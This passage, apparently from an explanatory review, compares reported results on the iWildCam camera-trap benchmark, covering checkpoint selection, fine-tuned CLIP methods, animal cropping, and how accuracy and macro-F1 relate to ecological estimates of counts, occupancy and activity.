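| Best by accuracy | 66.6% | 36.6% | 68.6% |
| Best by macro-F1 | 64.1% | 38.3% | 69.0% |
| 2021 baseline (Koh and colleagues) | 62.7% | 37.4% | 71.6% |

Choosing checkpoints by one metric raises the validation score on that metric by about 2 points and lowers the other by a similar amount. Two research groups could train the same network and report different scores only because they chose checkpoints differently. The paper therefore recommends that researchers select a checkpoint separately for each metric and state clearly which metric they used.

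The checkpoint chosen for its accuracy is 2.5 points more accurate than the other on the validation set but 0.4 points less accurate on the test set. Both checkpoints beat the 2021 baseline on validation accuracy and trail it on test accuracy, though the baseline's test accuracy varied by 2.5 points between runs. The paper concludes that validation and test scores on iWildCam are only weakly correlated, which leaves developers without a reliable guide to test performance. One would expect a weak correlation between scores on two small, random groups of cameras.

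The rerun also saved checkpoints more often, every 1,000 training steps instead of once per pass through the data. That alone raised the best validation accuracy from 64.7% to 66.6% and the best macro-F1 from 36.2% to 38.3%. With 129,809 training images in batches of 16, one pass takes about 8,100 steps, so there were about eight times as many checkpoints to choose from. Some of the gain is surely real, since good checkpoints can occur in the middle of a pass, but some must be luck, because the highest of 97 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 12.

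On FMoW, the paper found that the gain from smaller training batches did carry over to the test set, where worst-region accuracy rose by 3 points to about the level of a specialized robustness method.

### Fine-tuned CLIP networks

The newest scores in this group come from CLIP networks. The next table lists macro-F1 from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* for ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP networks, with the 2021 ResNet-50 for comparison. The paper took most of the competing methods' scores, including FLYP's, from an earlier study.

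| Method | Macro-F1, ID (%) | Macro-F1, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM (2021) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT, best mixing weight | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| CLIP, L2 penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| CLIP, CAR-FT | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| CLIP, StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 |
| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning trains CLIP's image network with a new output layer for the 182 classes. FLYP, short for "fine-tune like you pre-train", turns each label into a caption and continues CLIP's original training, which matches images with captions and updates both the image and text networks. StarFT adds captions with irrelevant details to FLYP and keeps the network's response to them close to the original CLIP's. SAE-FT, the paper's own method, uses a sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks CLIP's description of an image into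 separate visual features) and penalizes fine-tuning for activating features that the original network didn't activate for that image.

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP matches the 2021 network on the familiar cameras and beats it by 4.6 points on the new ones. FLYP adds another point. These gains at new cameras come without an equal gain at familiar ones, so CLIP's pretraining seems to help with the shift itself. It is unclear whether this puts the CLIP networks above the linear trend, because Miller and colleagues calculated macro-F1 on a filtered test set.

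The order of the CLIP methods is less certain. The five best OOD scores lie within 2.5 points of each other, and SAE-FT's score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. If the other methods' scores vary as much, even SAE-FT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is only about 1.9 standard errors. The ranking also differs on the familiar cameras, where StarFT scores highest. CAR-FT, which is designed to preserve CLIP's ability to recognize an image's context, trails ordinary fine-tuning by 1.4 points on the ID test and leads it by 1.4 on the OOD test.

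Staying close to the original network doesn't help much on iWildCam, where the original scores about 10%. Weight averaging with WiSE-FT does worse than plain fine-tuning on both test sets. The L2 penalty, which matched SAE-FT on FMoW, scores 3.4 points lower than SAE-FT on new cameras in iWildCam. The paper's explanation is that iWildCam requires the network to change more, and that SAE-FT allows this because it lets the network reweight features it already has.

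The 38.1% is the highest OOD figure in that comparison, but not an upper limit for iWildCam. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes ViT-B/16 as much less robust than the larger ViT-L/14. Its method leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small network alongside it to learn what CLIP lacks. For each new camera, the system adjusts its predictions once, using a few unlabelled photos from that camera, without going back to the training data.

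Chi and colleagues report that their system, using ViT-B/16, scores 5.1 points higher in macro-F1 than VDPG, an earlier method that works only on CLIP's output features. Their system uses information about the test camera that the networks in the table don't have, so its scores should be compared separately. A gain in macro-F1 can come from improvement at most cameras or at only a few with rare species.

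### Cropping to the animal

In the 2018 experiments on American camera traps, cropping photos to the animal roughly halved the errors at unseen locations. Gadot, Istrate and colleagues (2024) tested cropping on a much larger scale in *To crop or not to crop* and scored it by macro-F1. They first ran a detector that finds animals of any species, then classified only the part of the photo inside the detector's box.

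Cropping improved macro-F1 by around 25%, presumably in relative terms, on a very large dataset with many rare species. The improvement also appeared on a large public dataset and a smaller public benchmark. If ERM's OOD score of 31.0% on iWildCam rose by a quarter, it would reach about 39%, slightly above the best CLIP network in the table, but the same gain may not apply to the 48 test cameras.

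Cropping removes misleading background and enlarges small animals, which Gadot and colleagues single out as a continuing difficulty. However, the classifier cannot identify an animal that the detector misses.

Koh and colleagues left the animal detector MegaDetector out of their baselines because its training data isn't public, which makes controlled experiments difficult, and because boxes around animals cost more to collect than species labels. They accept leaderboard entries that use it but mark them separately. Comparing scores with and without MegaDetector cropping therefore means comparing different training data as well as different methods.

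### Papers that report accuracy alone

Some work on iWildCam does not report macro-F1. The Kaggle competition from which WILDS took its photos focused on average accuracy. Yuan and colleagues report ID and OOD accuracy, the share of photos whose top-ranked label is correct, for four CLIP networks. One of these, ViT-B/16, is also in the table above, but the results can't be compared because the table gives only macro-F1.

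No formula converts accuracy into macro-F1 or the reverse. Model A in the worked example has 99% accuracy and 66.5% macro-F1, and if it also called every deer empty, it would have 90% and 31.6%. A gain in accuracy at new cameras may mean that the method recognizes more species, or just that it is better at spotting empty frames. In the 2021 baselines, Group DRO is about as accurate as ERM but 7 points worse on macro-F1.

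Macro-F1 gives the empty class no more weight than a species photographed twice. This matters to a user with a million photos, most of them empty, who cares a great deal about how many empty frames the model can remove.

### Whether either score predicts ecological estimates

Ecologists mostly use the labels to estimate how often a species passes, how many sites it lives at and when it is active. To test whether accuracy or macro-F1 predicts the quality of those estimates, one would compare estimates made from the model's labels with estimates made from the experts' labels. The iWildCam scores above don't include this comparison, but the way the two metrics are calculated shows that both can miss errors that matter.

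Start with counts. The number of photos that a model labels as species k, divided by the true number, is

(TP_k + FP_k) / (TP_k + FN_k) = recall_k / precision_k

F1 doesn't determine this ratio. All three models below have the same F1 for a species:

| Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 72% | 50% too high |
| 72% | 72% | 72% | correct |
| 90% | 60% | 72% | 33% too low |

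A mediocre model can give a perfect count if its misses and false labels cancel out, but a comparison between sites is valid only if they cancel in the same way at each camera.

Occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives, is more sensitive to false labels. Suppose that a species lives at 5 of 48 cameras, every camera has 194 photos, and the species appears in 10 photos at each of the five. The model finds all 50 but also mislabels one in a thousand photos at the other 43 cameras as the species, which makes about 8 false labels. The species' F1 is 92%, and the errors lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But each of the 43 cameras has an 18% chance of at least one false label, so on average 7 or 8 of them seem to have the species. Occupancy is then estimated at 26% instead of 10%.

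If all 8 false labels came from one camera with a misleading tree stump, the F1 would be the same but occupancy would be 12.5%. Neither accuracy nor macro-F1 depends on which cameras the errors come from.

Estimates of a species' activity pattern depend on when a model's errors occur. If a species appears equally often by day and by night, and a model finds 90% of its daytime photos and 45% of its infrared nighttime photos with no false labels, only a third of the species' activity seems to occur at night. A model that finds 67.5% of both has the same F1 and gets the pattern right.

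Macro-F1 is still better than accuracy at revealing failures on rare species. Someone relying on Model A in the worked example would wrongly conclude that no ocelots live in the area, and the model's 99% accuracy would not reveal the error. A high macro-F1 at least means that the model finds most species and doesn't predict them far too often.

For a single rare species, recall may be the most useful metric. In the occupancy example, a person could check all 58 photos labeled as that species in a few minutes and remove every false label, but finding missed animals would mean going through thousands of photos. Koh and colleagues mention a related approach, in which the model passes its uncertain photos to wildlife experts. They warn that it is hard to keep the share of such photos at a chosen level when the data shift, as happens with a new camera, so the amount of checking would have to be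 measured at each site.
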